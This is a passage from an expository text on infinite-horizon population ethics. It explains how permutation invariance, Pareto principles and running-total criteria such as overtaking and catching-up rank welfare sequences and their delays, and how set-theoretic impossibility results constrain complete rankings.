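The relabelling argument does not apply to (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) if the first entry is the first moment of time. Moving every entry one place later turns this sequence into its delay, (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), but it turns the delay into (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which is not the original. Because the shift does not swap the two sequences, a rule can rank one above the other without contradiction. The argument from Stationarity in the opening section favours the sequence that starts with 1, and its advantage is one half under rules based on averages.

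A shared past has the same effect as a first moment. Suppose two histories agree in every year up to the present, and then one continues 1, 0, 1, 0 and the other 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting all the dates would also shift the shared years, so it would not turn either history into the other.

### Relabelling both worlds or rearranging one

The argument about u and v applies the same relabelling to both worlds. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, state the general principle. If π is a rearrangement of the positions, and π(w) is the world that results from rearranging w in this way, *Permutation Invariance* requires that

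w ≽ v if and only if π(w) ≽ π(v).

Full anonymity is the much stronger requirement that w ~ π(w), meaning that rearranging the entries of one world always leaves it equally good. The opening section showed that moving infinitely many entries can turn (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) into (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Full anonymity therefore makes these two sequences equally good, which contradicts Strong Pareto. Permutation Invariance does not contradict Strong Pareto here, because it rearranges both sequences in the same way. After any such rearrangement, the second sequence still has an extra unit at one position and no less at any other.

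The implications of Permutation Invariance depend on which rearrangements count as mere relabelling. If the positions are years, relabelling should preserve their order and spacing. On a calendar without a beginning, only shifts by a whole number of years do this. A calendar with a first year allows no such shifts, so the principle doesn't restrict how one-sided sequences are ranked.

Goodman and Lederman instead assume that the positions are people, who have no natural order, and allow every rearrangement. They point out that a single generation might contain infinitely many people, and we would then have no order in which to add up their welfare. If every rearrangement is allowed, u and v are not equally good. To adapt their proof, let w have a 1 only at the multiples of four. By Strong Pareto, u is better than w, so if u and v were equally good, v would also be better than w. But a rearrangement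 can swap the odd numbers, where v has its ones, with the multiples of four, where w has its ones, and leave the other positions fixed. This turns v into w and w into v, so w would also have to be better than v, which is a contradiction.

That leaves u and v incomparable. Goodman and Lederman then determine the limits on what any ranking can compare if it satisfies both Strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance. When every welfare level is 0 or 1, such a ranking can put w at least as high as v only if finitely many people do better in v and at least as many do better in w. For worlds with any finite number of welfare levels, they reach a similar result by adding the axiom that if w is at least as good as v, averaging each of them with a third world in the same proportions preserves this. A ranking can then put w at least as high as v only if, when each person's welfare in v is subtracted from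 their welfare in w, the differences add up to zero or more, or to positive infinity, whatever order we add them in.

These results allow (1, 1, 1, ...) to be better than (0, 1, 1, ...), since they differ at only one position. But (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and its delayed version, (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), are incomparable, because each is higher at infinitely many positions. If the positions had an order, we could at least ask which sequence was ahead at each stage.

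### The isomorphism principle

Hamkins and Montero (2000), in *With infinite utility, more needn't be better*, defend an isomorphism principle, which implies that a two-sided sequence is exactly as good as any shift of it. As Lauwers and Vallentyne state the principle, any world is exactly as good as an isomorphic copy of itself. Two worlds are isomorphic if we can pair their positions one to one so that paired positions have equal welfare. If the positions have a structure, as times do, the pairing must also preserve it.

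Hamkins and Montero give the example of a football team with infinitely many players, whose talent levels are (..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ...). A trainer raises every player's level by one, giving (..., −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, ...). The team has exactly one player at each integer level both before and after the training. They conclude that the team has not improved, because only the pattern of talent levels matters and it has not changed.

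Lauwers and Vallentyne reply that we first need to know whether the basic positions are players or places on the field. If every player improves by one and then takes the place of the player who used to be one better, the talent at each place is unchanged. They agree that the team is no better in that case, but disagree if the talent at every place rises.

Their argument begins with a team on which everyone has talent 0. Raising one player's talent to 1 increases the total from 0 to 1, so the team improves. Raising everyone else's talent to 1 as well cannot make the team worse, so a team of ones is better than a team of zeros. They then add the principle of Zero Independence, under which adding the same amounts to two worlds, position by position, does not change how they rank. If we add (..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ...) to both the team of zeros and the team of ones, we get Hamkins and Montero's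 team before and after training. So the trained team is better, and the isomorphism principle is false.

This reply works if we already know which position in one world corresponds to which position in the other. Adding and subtracting position by position assumes such a matching, and Lauwers and Vallentyne consider only cases in which the two worlds have the same positions. Someone comparing two separate teams could pair each position in the trained team with the next position up in the untrained team. Every difference would then be zero, and Zero Independence would give no reason to prefer either team.

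Hamkins and Montero also describe two people, Dan and Daniela, who each spend an eternity travelling from hell to heaven. Each life has the daily welfare levels (..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ...), but Daniela reaches every level a day after Dan. Hamkins and Montero think we should be indifferent between the two lives. Askell responds that a Pareto principle about people does not rank the two lives, and that a ranking based on times depends on how we match the days. If Dan and Daniela share a calendar, Dan is better off every day. If each lives alone in a separate world, we can instead pair each of Dan's days with Daniela's following day, and then neither is ever better off. So Daniela's life is worse than Dan's only if something outside the two lives, such as a shared calendar, fixes the date.

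Askell objects that the isomorphism principle rests on confusing copying a pair of worlds with copying a single world. If two chairs stand next to each other, exact copies of both in the same arrangement also do, but one of the original chairs need not stand next to a copy of the other. "At least as good as" could work in the same way. Copying both worlds would preserve their ranking, but a world could still be better or worse than its own copy.

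### Askell's argument for widespread incomparability

Askell takes people as the positions and assumes four axioms. Under Pareto, if two worlds have the same inhabitants, one is better when someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off, and the two are equally good when everyone is equally well off in both. Transitivity requires that if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Under qualitativeness, if two pairs of worlds differ only in who the particular people are, they must have the same ranking. The Permutation Principle guarantees that such pairs exist. For any two worlds and any way of giving their inhabitants one another's lives, there is another pair of worlds in which they live those lives.

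Together these axioms make many infinite worlds incomparable, including some that look easy to rank. Jonsson calls one such case Cycles, and Askell describes it as a choice between a mansion and a shack. The case compares two worlds, G and B, with one person living in each period and nobody existing in both worlds. In G, two good periods alternate with one bad period, so the sequence is (2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, ...). In B, two bad periods alternate with one good period, which gives (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, ...).

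G seems clearly better. To show that the axioms do not allow this conclusion, we divide each population into three infinite groups and let their members exchange lives. Everyone in P1 exchanges with someone in Q1, everyone in P2 with someone in Q2, and everyone in P3 with someone in Q3. World G* has the same sequence as G but contains the people of B, and world B* has the same sequence as B but contains the people of G.

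| Group | G | B | G* | B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: everyone with 2 in G | 2 | | | 2 |
| P2: every second person with 1 in G | 1 | | | 2 |
| P3: everyone else in G | 1 | | | 1 |
| Q1: every second person with 2 in B | | 2 | 2 | |
| Q2: everyone else with 2 in B | | 2 | 1 | |
| Q3: everyone with 1 in B | | 1 | 1 | |

Suppose G is at least as good as B. By qualitativeness, G* is at least as good as B*. The people in Q2 are better off in B than in G*, and nobody is worse off, so B is better than G* by Pareto. The people in P2 are better off in B* than in G, and again nobody is worse off, so B* is better than G. Putting these together gives

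G ≽ B ≻ G* ≽ B* ≻ G.

By Transitivity, G would be better than itself. So G is not at least as good as B. To show that B is not at least as good as G either, we repeat the argument with groups chosen so that infinitely many people with 1 in B exchange lives with people who have 2 in G. Neither world is at least as good as the other, so they are incomparable rather than equally good.

Askell proves the same for any two worlds that share no inhabitants, if both worlds have the same lowest and highest welfare levels and each has infinitely many people at both levels. This covers (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and its delay if the delay changes who is born. Further results extend the conclusion to many worlds that share some or all of their inhabitants.

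Suppose a delay leaves the first period empty and changes who is born, but not how well successive lives go. Every life in the original world then has a partner in the delayed world with the same welfare. If partners exchange lives, everyone is as well off as before, so by Pareto each new world is exactly as good as the old world with the same inhabitants. If the original were better than the delayed world, then by qualitativeness the delayed world would also have to be better than the original. So neither can be better, even if the original sequence is (1, 2, 3, ...) and everyone born after the delay is worse off than whoever would have been born at the same time without it.

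The Permutation Principle is the easiest of the four axioms to doubt. It requires that Ann could have lived Ben's life, at Ben's time and with Ben's parents, but Parfit thinks people could not have been conceived at a very different time. Askell considers the related view that people could not have had different parents and replies that the argument needs only logically possible worlds. It may be impossible for Bill Clinton to have been his own father's father, but this is not a logical contradiction. Askell adds that facts about ancestry have no moral importance that could make otherwise incomparable worlds comparable.

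### Wilkinson's and Jonsson's replies

Wilkinson accepts that the argument is valid and takes this as a reason to give up Pareto for people. In a case called Firing Line, infinitely many people stand in a row, and either every second person or every fifth person will die. Of the first 100 people, 50 die in one outcome and 20 in the other. An argument adapted from Askell's implies that these outcomes are incomparable too. Wilkinson finds this unacceptable because we face a similar choice whenever our actions affect infinitely many future people. If Pareto applies to positions in space and time instead, we can say that the outcome with fewer deaths in each stretch of the row is better.

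Askell would answer that ethics is about people, not about how welfare is spread across space and time. As with the generations in Freezer, a world can be better in every region and still be worse for people. Suppose that on each of infinitely many islands, three of the four people are happy in one world and only one of the four is happy in another. If the same people exist in both worlds but live on different islands, the second world can be better for infinitely many of them and worse for nobody.

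Both sides have to accept something unattractive, and the choice between them matters a great deal for delays. Delays in the real world change who is born, so Askell's axioms leave most of the resulting worlds unranked. Anyone who thinks such delays can make things better or worse needs positions that do not depend on who occupies them.

Jonsson reaches this conclusion without treating times as what matters. If positions are people at times, they come in an order. A particular individual could perhaps have been born at another time, but it makes no sense to say that "whoever is born in period 3" could have been born in period 4. Exchanging lives between the inhabitants of G and B changes nothing, because G* has the same welfare as G at every position. Askell's argument depends on B being better than G*, which on this view is no more plausible than B being better than G. The running total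 of G's welfare minus B's is 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3 and so on, which is always positive and grows without limit.

This verdict does not require a precise matching. If G started a period late, its sequence would be (0, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, ...). It would be behind B at first but ahead from period 5 onward, and its lead would still grow without limit. The matching matters much more when we compare (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) with its delayed version, because shifting the matching by one step makes the two sequences identical.

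Jonsson also uses Freezer to argue that those who accept Pareto for people can hardly object when other theories rely on the order of births, because their own rankings depend on it too. Suppose living conditions alternate between 1 and 2. If we thaw the embryos in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, ..., the person from embryo 1 has welfare 1. If we thaw them in the order 3, 1, 5, 2, 7, 4, 9, 6, ..., that person has welfare 2, and everyone else has the same welfare as before. Pareto for people therefore ranks the second future higher, although conditions in every period are the same and only the order of thawing has changed.

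### When observers disagree about time

Wilkinson's matching relies on distances in space and time, which according to special relativity depend on how fast the observer is moving. Observers disagree about the order of two events, as in Cain's example, only if light from one could not reach the other before the second occurs. They agree on the order of successive events on a single planet, so the government's choice of when to found its settlement is unaffected. The difficulty arises when welfare occurs in places that are far apart or moving relative to each other.

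In *Infinite aggregation*, Wilkinson compares worlds of this kind by adding up value outwards from a starting point. We add up the value within a given distance of that point in each world, take the difference between the two totals, and let the distance grow. In the basic version of the rule, a world is better if its total eventually stays larger for every starting point. Distance combines space and time by the Pythagorean theorem, so d² = Δx² + Δt² with one dimension of space.

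Wilkinson tests this rule on an imaginary planet called Erid, where happy people are born at regular intervals forever. A spacecraft can pass by or visit, and a visit would set Erid and its star moving. Nobody's life would be better or worse. Suppose one person is born each year and the visit accelerates the planet to four fifths of the speed of light. Moving clocks run slow by a factor of 1/√(1 − v²), where v is the speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Here that factor is 5/3. An observer who stays behind counts about 100 births in a century if Erid is left alone, but only about 60 if it is set moving. For an observer moving at the velocity the visit would give Erid, these counts are swapped. The rule therefore favours leaving Erid alone on the first observer's measurements and visiting on the second's. Even a tiny change in the planet's speed produces this reversal.

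Wilkinson rejects letting the ranking depend on the speed of the person who makes it, because an outcome could then become better just because that person accelerated. Wilkinson also rejects requiring observers at every speed to agree on the ranking, because then we could not compare the two outcomes for Erid.

Wilkinson's own solution replaces d with a measure of separation on which all observers agree, the spacetime interval. If we choose units in which light has speed 1, it is given by

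s² = Δx² + Δy² + Δz² − Δt².

The interval between two events on the path of an object moving at a steady speed corresponds to the time a clock travelling with the object would record. Each birth on the moving Erid is therefore the same interval from the point where the two paths separate as the corresponding birth on the undisturbed Erid. The gains and losses cancel, so the two outcomes are equally good.

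The interval creates its own problem because the set of points within a given interval of a starting point extends forever along the paths that light would take. This set has infinite volume and can contain infinitely many valuable events. The outcomes' shared past helps here too, since a choice can affect only points that the agent could reach at or below the speed of light. If the starting point lies in the agent's past, only a finite part of each set overlaps with the region that the choice can affect, so the difference in value within the set is finite. Under the new rule, one world is better if its total eventually stays ahead from at least one starting point that gives finite differences, and does not eventually stay behind from any such point. This version of the rule can produce rankings that are not transitive, but Wilkinson proposes a refinement to prevent this.

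The matching has to change in the same way, so Wilkinson pairs future points by their intervals from points that the choice cannot affect, rather than by their separate distances in space and time from shared events. In general relativity, matter curves spacetime, so a choice that moves matter can change these intervals. A point in one outcome may then have several counterparts in the other, or none. Wilkinson responds that the rule needs only the total difference in each region, so we can count a missing counterpart as zero and add the values of multiple counterparts. Wilkinson expects this to work in most realistic spacetimes but has not proved it.

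## Working out the effect of a delay from running totals

After matching the entries in the two worlds, we add up the differences between them. From here on, the positions are numbered periods with a first period, and period n in one world corresponds to period n in the other.

### The running difference

The running difference between u and v after n periods is

Dₙ = (u₁ + u₂ + ... + uₙ) − (v₁ + v₂ + ... + vₙ).

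As the opening section showed, a delay lowers the running total at position n by uₙ, so when v is the delayed sequence (0, u),

Dₙ = uₙ.

The first five periods of (3, 1, 4, 1, 5, ...) illustrate this:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of u | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 14 |
| Running total of (0, u) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Running difference | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The delay lowers the total over the first five periods by 5, because it pushes the fifth period's welfare into the sixth. Welfare in earlier periods doesn't affect this figure. Delaying (100, 0, 0, ...) therefore lowers the running total by 100 after one period and leaves it unchanged after two or more.

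If the inserted period has welfare c, the running difference is uₙ − c. In Ramsey's savings example, enjoyment approaches 8 units a year and the inserted time is worth 3 units a year. The difference therefore approaches 5, which is Ramsey's loss per year of delay.

Inserting k zeros pushes the last k entries past the horizon, so for n ≥ k

Dₙ = uₙ + uₙ₋₁ + ... + uₙ₋ₖ₊₁.

A longer delay can be easier to assess than a shorter one. If (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is delayed by one period, the original's running total minus the delayed sequence's is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. If it is delayed by two periods, the difference is 1 in every period, because (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) differs from the original only in period 1.

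The position of the inserted zero has no lasting effect. If the zero comes after the first m entries, the running difference is 0 through period m and uₙ in every later period n. An idle year a thousand years from now eventually leaves the same shortfall as an idle year today. Finite Anonymity leads to the same conclusion, since moving the zero from the front to position m + 1 rearranges only the first m + 1 entries.

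Jonsson and Voorneveld also use the identity in reverse, to turn other comparisons into questions about delays. For any two sequences u and v, let s = (D₁, D₂, D₃, ...) be the sequence of differences between their running totals. Subtracting the delayed sequence (0, s) from s gives D₁, D₂ − D₁, D₃ − D₂ and so on, which are the entries of u − v. If a ranking depends only on such differences, u is at least as good as v exactly when s is at least as good as its own delay. For example, if u − v = (2, −1, 0, 0, ...), then s = (2, 1, 1, 1, ...), and delaying s lowers its running total by 1 in the long run, which equals the sum of 2 and −1. This step requires s to be bounded, because Jonsson and Voorneveld consider only bounded sequences.

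### Three criteria

The running difference usually changes from period to period, so we need a rule that turns the whole series D₁, D₂, D₃, ... into a ranking. Three of the four utilitarian rules that Jonsson and Voorneveld list do this directly:

- Under the *Basu–Mitra criterion*, u ≽ v if there is a period T such that D_T ≥ 0 and uₙ ≥ vₙ for every n ≥ T.
- Under the *overtaking criterion* of von Weizsäcker, u ≽ v if there is a period T such that Dₙ ≥ 0 for every n ≥ T.
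- Under the *catching-up criterion* of Gale, u ≽ v if lim inf Dₙ ≥ 0. This means that for every positive number ε, however small, Dₙ is greater than −ε from some period onward.

In each case, u is better than v if u ≽ v holds and v ≽ u does not. The two are equally good if both hold, and unranked if neither does.

The Basu–Mitra criterion is the most cautious, because it requires u to do at least as well as v in every period from some point on. Overtaking allows v to do better in some later periods, as long as the running total for u eventually stays at or above the total for v. Catching-up also allows the total for u to remain below the total for v if the deficit shrinks towards zero. When the Basu–Mitra criterion ranks a pair, the other two rank it the same way. When overtaking ranks u at least as good as v, catching-up does too, although it sometimes ranks the two as equal where overtaking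 ranks one strictly higher.

Writers use the name "overtaking" for different rules. Vallentyne's proposal, which Cain attacked with the growing sphere, requires Dₙ to be strictly positive from some point on. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, requires lim inf Dₙ > 0, so that the lead eventually stays above some fixed positive amount. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, uses the name for the catching-up rule.

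The choice between "at least" and "greater than" matters for (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), whose running total minus that of its delayed version is 1, 0, 1, 0, .... The original is better under "at least", because its total is never lower and is higher after every odd period, but neither is better under "greater than", because the totals are equal after every even period. Below, "overtaking" means the "at least" version unless stated otherwise.

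### Verdicts on a one-period delay

The following table compares u with (0, u). The "greater than" column requires Dₙ > 0 from some period onward. The sequence in the last row has a 1 in periods 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 in all other periods.

| u | Dₙ | Basu–Mitra | Overtaking, "at least" | Overtaking, "greater than" | Catching-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, ...) | 1, 1, 1, ... | Original better | Original better | Original better | Original better |
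| (−1, −1, −1, ...) | −1, −1, −1, ... | Delay better | Delay better | Delay better | Delay better |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) | 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | Unranked | Original better | Unranked | Original better |
| (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) | 1, −1, 1, −1, ... | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |
| (1, 1/2, 1/4, ...) | 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... | Unranked | Original better | Original better | Equal |
| (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, ...) | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, ... | Unranked | Original better | Unranked | Original better |

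The delay in the second row is a gain even though every bad period still happens. Each comes one period later, so at every date the total suffering so far is one unit less than it would have been without the delay.

In the fifth row, both sequences add up to 2, and only catching-up treats them as equally good. Overtaking favours the original because its lead never reaches zero. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, regards a similar preference, for (1, 0, 0, ...) over (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...), as a type of impatience. We can avoid this preference by first checking whether the differences have a finite sum. The Basu–Mitra criterion has a different defect. It ranks the original higher whenever we cut both sequences off after the same number of periods and fill the rest with zeros, but it does not rank the complete sequences.

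In the last row, overtaking and catching-up count the delay as a loss, even though the original is ahead after only 19 of the first million periods and level after all the others. Limit-discounted utilitarianism, the fourth rule on Jonsson and Voorneveld's list, does not count this delay as a loss.

Under catching-up, the effect of inserting a period worth c depends on c and the later entries of u. Let L be the lim inf of those entries and H their lim sup, roughly the lowest and highest levels that the sequence keeps approaching. If L and H both equal c, the new sequence is as good as the original. Otherwise it is worse if c is at most L, better if c is at least H, and unranked against the original if c lies strictly between them. For (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), L is 0 and H is 1, so inserting a 0 makes the sequence worse, inserting a 1 makes it better, and inserting 1/2 leaves the two sequences unranked.

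Jonsson gives an example of how such a gap affects a choice. An agent can take a reward of 2 or a reward of c, and after either choice the rewards alternate between 0 and 2. The first choice gives (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) and the second gives (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...). The running difference alternates between 2 − c and −c, so overtaking and catching-up do not rank the two sequences when c is between 0 and 2. The agent then has no optimal choice if an optimal choice must be at least as good as every alternative, but both choices are optimal if it is enough that no alternative is better. Both remain optimal when c rises from 0.01 to 1.99, even though this makes the second choice strictly better than it was, by Strong Pareto.

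### Moving one event or delaying everything

Suppose a festival worth 5 takes place in period 1 and every later period is worth 1. Swapping the festival with the ordinary period after it turns (5, 1, 1, ...) into (1, 5, 1, ...). The difference between their running totals is 4 after period 1 and 0 from then on, so the two sequences are equally good under all three criteria.

Delaying everything instead gives (0, 5, 1, 1, ...), with running differences of 5, 1, 1, 1, .... The lasting loss is 1, the value of an ordinary period. The size of the festival does not matter, since both running totals include it from period 2 onward. If the later periods were worth −1, delaying everything would be an improvement, even though it would postpone the only good event.

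We can postpone the festival by any finite number of periods without making the sequence worse. If it trades places with the ordinary period in position 1,001, the running difference is 4 for the first thousand periods and 0 afterwards. But if the organisers postpone the festival by one period every time it is due, it never happens, and the result is (1, 1, 1, ...), whose running total is 4 lower than the original's at every date.

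### Inserting infinitely many zeros

A finite delay pushes a fixed number of entries past the horizon. If we insert zeros forever, this number keeps growing. Let z(n) be the number of inserted zeros among the first n positions. The other positions hold the first n − z(n) entries of u, so Dₙ is the sum of the last z(n) of u's first n entries.

For (1, 1, 1, ...), the running difference is z(n), which grows without limit even when the pauses are very rare. If the zeros occupy only positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the loss is 9 after a thousand periods and 19 after a million, while the long-run average stays at 1. The original is better by Strong Pareto, however rare the zeros are. An endless series of pauses in (1, 1, 1, ...) is also worse than a single delay of any finite length, because z(n) eventually exceeds the number of periods in that delay.

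These criteria do not assign a size to an unlimited loss, but Ord does. When a zero follows every 1, the zeros are in the even positions, and Ord counts those positions as half of an infinite number ω, rounded down.

Spreading sometimes causes only a limited loss. If we put a zero after every entry of (1, 1/2, 1/4, ...), the total is still 2 and the difference between the running totals shrinks to 0. Catching-up ranks the two sequences as equally good, while overtaking ranks the original higher because its running total is ahead from period 2 onward.

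The sequence (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) lies between these extremes. Its entries shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite. Delaying it by one period costs 1/n after n periods, which also shrinks to nothing, so the delay makes no difference under catching-up. The same is true of any finite delay. But if we put a zero after every entry, then after 100 periods the running difference is

1/51 + 1/52 + ... + 1/100 ≈ 0.69,

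and as n grows it approaches the natural logarithm of 2, which is also about 0.69. Spreading therefore makes this sequence worse, although any finite number of the inserted zeros would have made no difference. We can't work out the effect of infinitely many zeros by adding up the long-run effects of inserting them one at a time.

### Moving the zero point of welfare

We could measure welfare from a different zero point, just as we can measure temperature from the freezing point of water or from absolute zero. This adds the same number to every entry of both sequences, so the differences between them do not change, and neither does any ranking based on those differences. Jonsson points out that the zero point can even vary from period to period, as long as both sequences use the same one in each period.

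Inserting a zero is not neutral in this way, because the number 0 now stands for a different level of welfare:

| Zero point | Original world | The same delayed world | Original world with a new 0 in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | (1, 1, 1, ...) | (0, 1, 1, ...) | (0, 1, 1, ...) |
| One unit higher | (0, 0, 0, ...) | (−1, 0, 0, ...) | (0, 0, 0, ...) |
| Two units higher | (−1, −1, −1, ...) | (−2, −1, −1, ...) | (0, −1, −1, ...) |

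The delayed world in the third column is one unit worse than the original in every row. The world in the last column is worse than the original in the first row, just as good in the second and better in the third, because the period inserted at the front is better in each successive row. To avoid this confusion, we should specify what happens during the inserted period and score it on the same scale as the other periods. The running difference uₙ − c is then the same on every scale, since changing the scale shifts uₙ and c by the same amount.

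This does not work if nobody lives in the inserted period. Suppose one person lives in each period of (1, 1, 1, ...), and a delay adds an empty period, which we count as 0. We then decide that each of these lives is worth −1 compared with no life at all, so we lower each person's score by two. The empty period stays at 0 because it has nobody whose score we could lower. The original world becomes (−1, −1, −1, ...) and the delayed one becomes (0, −1, −1, ...), so the delay is now an improvement. The zero point is more than a choice of scale here, because it marks which lives are worth adding to the world.

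### Why every explicit rule leaves some pairs unranked

All three criteria leave (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) and its delayed version unranked. A more complete rule could rank this pair, but Zame and Lauwers show that no explicit rule can rank every pair of sequences while satisfying Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity.

We can follow the main idea of Zame's proof with sequences of zeros and ones. Suppose a complete and transitive ranking satisfies both requirements. We generate two sequences by tossing a fair coin for every entry, and assume there is a well-defined probability that the first is better than the second. By Finite Anonymity, rearranging finitely many entries of either sequence doesn't change how they compare. The Hewitt–Savage zero–one law then implies that the probability is either 0 or 1. By symmetry, the second sequence is better than the first with the same probability. Both probabilities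 can't be 1, so both are 0, and the two sequences are equally good with probability 1.

We can therefore choose a fixed sequence z that is as good as almost every random sequence. If we reverse the first toss of a random sequence, the result is just as random, so it too is almost certain to be as good as z. But reversing the toss adds or removes one unit at one position and changes nothing else, so by Strong Pareto the two versions can't be equally good. This contradiction means that the probability was not well defined or, in mathematical terms, that the ranking is not measurable.

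Zame connects this with the axioms of set theory. The Axiom of Choice lets us pick one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even if no rule determines which member to pick. The weaker Axiom of Dependent Choice allows only a sequence of choices, each of which may depend on the one before, and is enough for almost all of formal economics. Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which the weaker axiom holds and every set of real numbers is measurable. No ranking of this kind exists in that model, so the weaker axiom is not enough to prove that one exists. Zame also proves that, even with the full Axiom of Choice, nobody can define a ranking by a formula and prove that it meets all the requirements.

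Zame also claimed, wrongly, that every strict ranking which treats periods equally leaves almost all pairs unranked. In a correction with the same title as Zame's paper, Greinecker and Nielsen prove that a complete ranking can satisfy both requirements and make one sequence strictly better in almost every pair. The error does not affect Zame's main results, and the claim still holds for measurable rankings. For example, if we generate two sequences by coin tosses, the running difference is a random walk, which almost certainly keeps crossing zero, so none of the three criteria ranks the pair.

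However, a random sequence and its delayed copy are not independent. If coin tosses determine whether each entry of u is 0 or 1, the running difference between u and (0, u) is never negative and almost certainly equals 1 infinitely often, so overtaking and catching-up rank the original higher. If the entries are 1 and −1 instead, the running difference almost certainly keeps changing sign, and neither criterion ranks the two sequences.

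Lauwers reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, using a requirement weaker than Strong Pareto. This requirement, *Intermediate Pareto*, makes a sequence better only if infinitely many positions gain and none loses. For each infinite set of whole numbers n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < ..., Lauwers compares two sequences that both have zeros before n₁. The first then has ones from n₁ to n₂ − 1, zeros from n₂ to n₃ − 1, ones from n₃ to n₄ − 1, and so on. The second swaps the ones and zeros from n₁ onward. If the set contains every positive whole number, the two sequences are (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and its delay.

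Lauwers shows that we can always change the verdict by removing numbers from the set. Suppose the second sequence is better. If we remove n₁, the old second sequence becomes the new first one, and the new second sequence is the old first one without its opening block of ones, so the new first sequence is better. In the other cases, Lauwers removes more numbers, so that one sequence gains enough ones relative to the other. The collection of sets for which the second sequence is better is therefore non-Ramsey, meaning that every infinite set of whole numbers has infinite subsets both inside and outside the collection. No such collection exists in Solovay's model. Dubey and Laguzzi (2020), in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*, add that a complete ranking requires strictly more of the Axiom of Choice than non-measurable or non-Ramsey sets do.

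With the full Axiom of Choice, we can extend overtaking to a complete ranking, but the result is arbitrary in just the cases that overtaking leaves unranked. Lauwers describes a method using a free ultrafilter, which consistently makes either that set or its complement decisive for every set of periods. One sequence is at least as good as another if its running total is at least as high in a decisive set of periods. For (1, −1, 1, −1, ...), the original is ahead of its delay after odd periods and behind after even ones. The delay is therefore a loss if the odd periods are decisive and a gain if the even ones are, and nothing about welfare favours either choice.

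Replacing Strong Pareto with Weak Pareto, which covers only sequences that are higher at every position, makes an explicit complete ranking compatible with Finite Anonymity in some cases. If the possible welfare levels are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can rank sequences by their lowest entry. This explicit rule is complete and satisfies both Weak Pareto and Finite Anonymity. It does not work if welfare can be any integer, because a sequence such as (−1, −2, −3, ...) has no lowest entry. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) reports Dubey's earlier result that no explicit complete ranking can satisfy both conditions in that case. Even where the rule works, it ignores everything except the lowest entry. It treats (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and its delay as equally good, but also (0, 1, 1, ...) and (0, 5, 5, ...).

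## Rules on which a delay never matters

The running-total criteria all count a one-period delay of (1, 1, 1, ...) as a loss, which some people find hard to accept. If Ann, Ben and Cleo live the same lives one period later, nobody is worse off, and the extra period contains nothing bad. In a finite history, the delay would push the last person's life past the end, but in an endless one, every unit of welfare in u also occurs in (0, u). This is the reasoning behind shift invariance, which requires that u and (0, u) always be equally good. No rule can satisfy both shift invariance and Strong Pareto.

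### The long-run average

The best-known rule of this kind ranks sequences by their long-run average, also called the Cesàro average. A delay lowers the running total at position n by uₙ, so it lowers the average of the first n entries by uₙ/n. After a thousand periods, for example, the running average is 1 for (1, 1, 1, ...) and 0.999 for (0, 1, 1, ...). If a sequence is bounded, meaning that its entries all stay between two fixed numbers, uₙ/n shrinks to zero as n grows. A bounded sequence that has a long-run average therefore has the same average after a delay of any finite number of periods.

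The rule does not cover steadily growing sequences such as (1, 2, 3, ...). Its first n entries average (n + 1)/2, and those of its delayed version average (n − 1)/2. Both averages grow without limit, and the gap between them is always 1.

Even a bounded sequence can lack a long-run average. One example is a sequence of one good period, two neutral ones, four good ones, eight neutral ones, and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before.

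| Block | Periods so far | Ones so far | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 zeros | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 ones | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 8 zeros | 15 | 5 | 1/3 |
| 16 ones | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 32 zeros | 63 | 21 | 1/3 |

The running average is exactly 1/3 at the end of every block of zeros and about 2/3 at the end of every block of ones, so it does not converge.

### Banach limits and medial limits

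A *Banach limit* is a linear function that gives every bounded sequence a value between the lim inf and lim sup of its entries. Removing the first entry of a sequence does not change its value. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich, 2024) points out that every Banach limit therefore gives a sequence u and its delay (0, u) the same value, since removing the first entry of (0, u) leaves u. For example, every Banach limit gives (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) the value 1/2, because this sequence and its delay have equal values and add up to (1, 1, 1, ...), which has value 1.

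The properties do not determine the value of the block sequence. Some Banach limits depend only on longer and longer stretches inside the blocks of ones, and so give the sequence the value 1. Others give it 0. Van Liedekerke and Lauwers (1997), in *Sacrificing the Patrol*, turn to the *medial limit*. It is also linear, but it must lie between the lowest and highest levels that the running average keeps approaching. It therefore equals the long-run average when one exists, and gives the block sequence a value between 1/3 and 2/3.

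The value's position in that range is arbitrary. Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, uses the Axiom of Choice to prove that linear rules with these bounds exist, and leaves open whether a proof could avoid the axiom.

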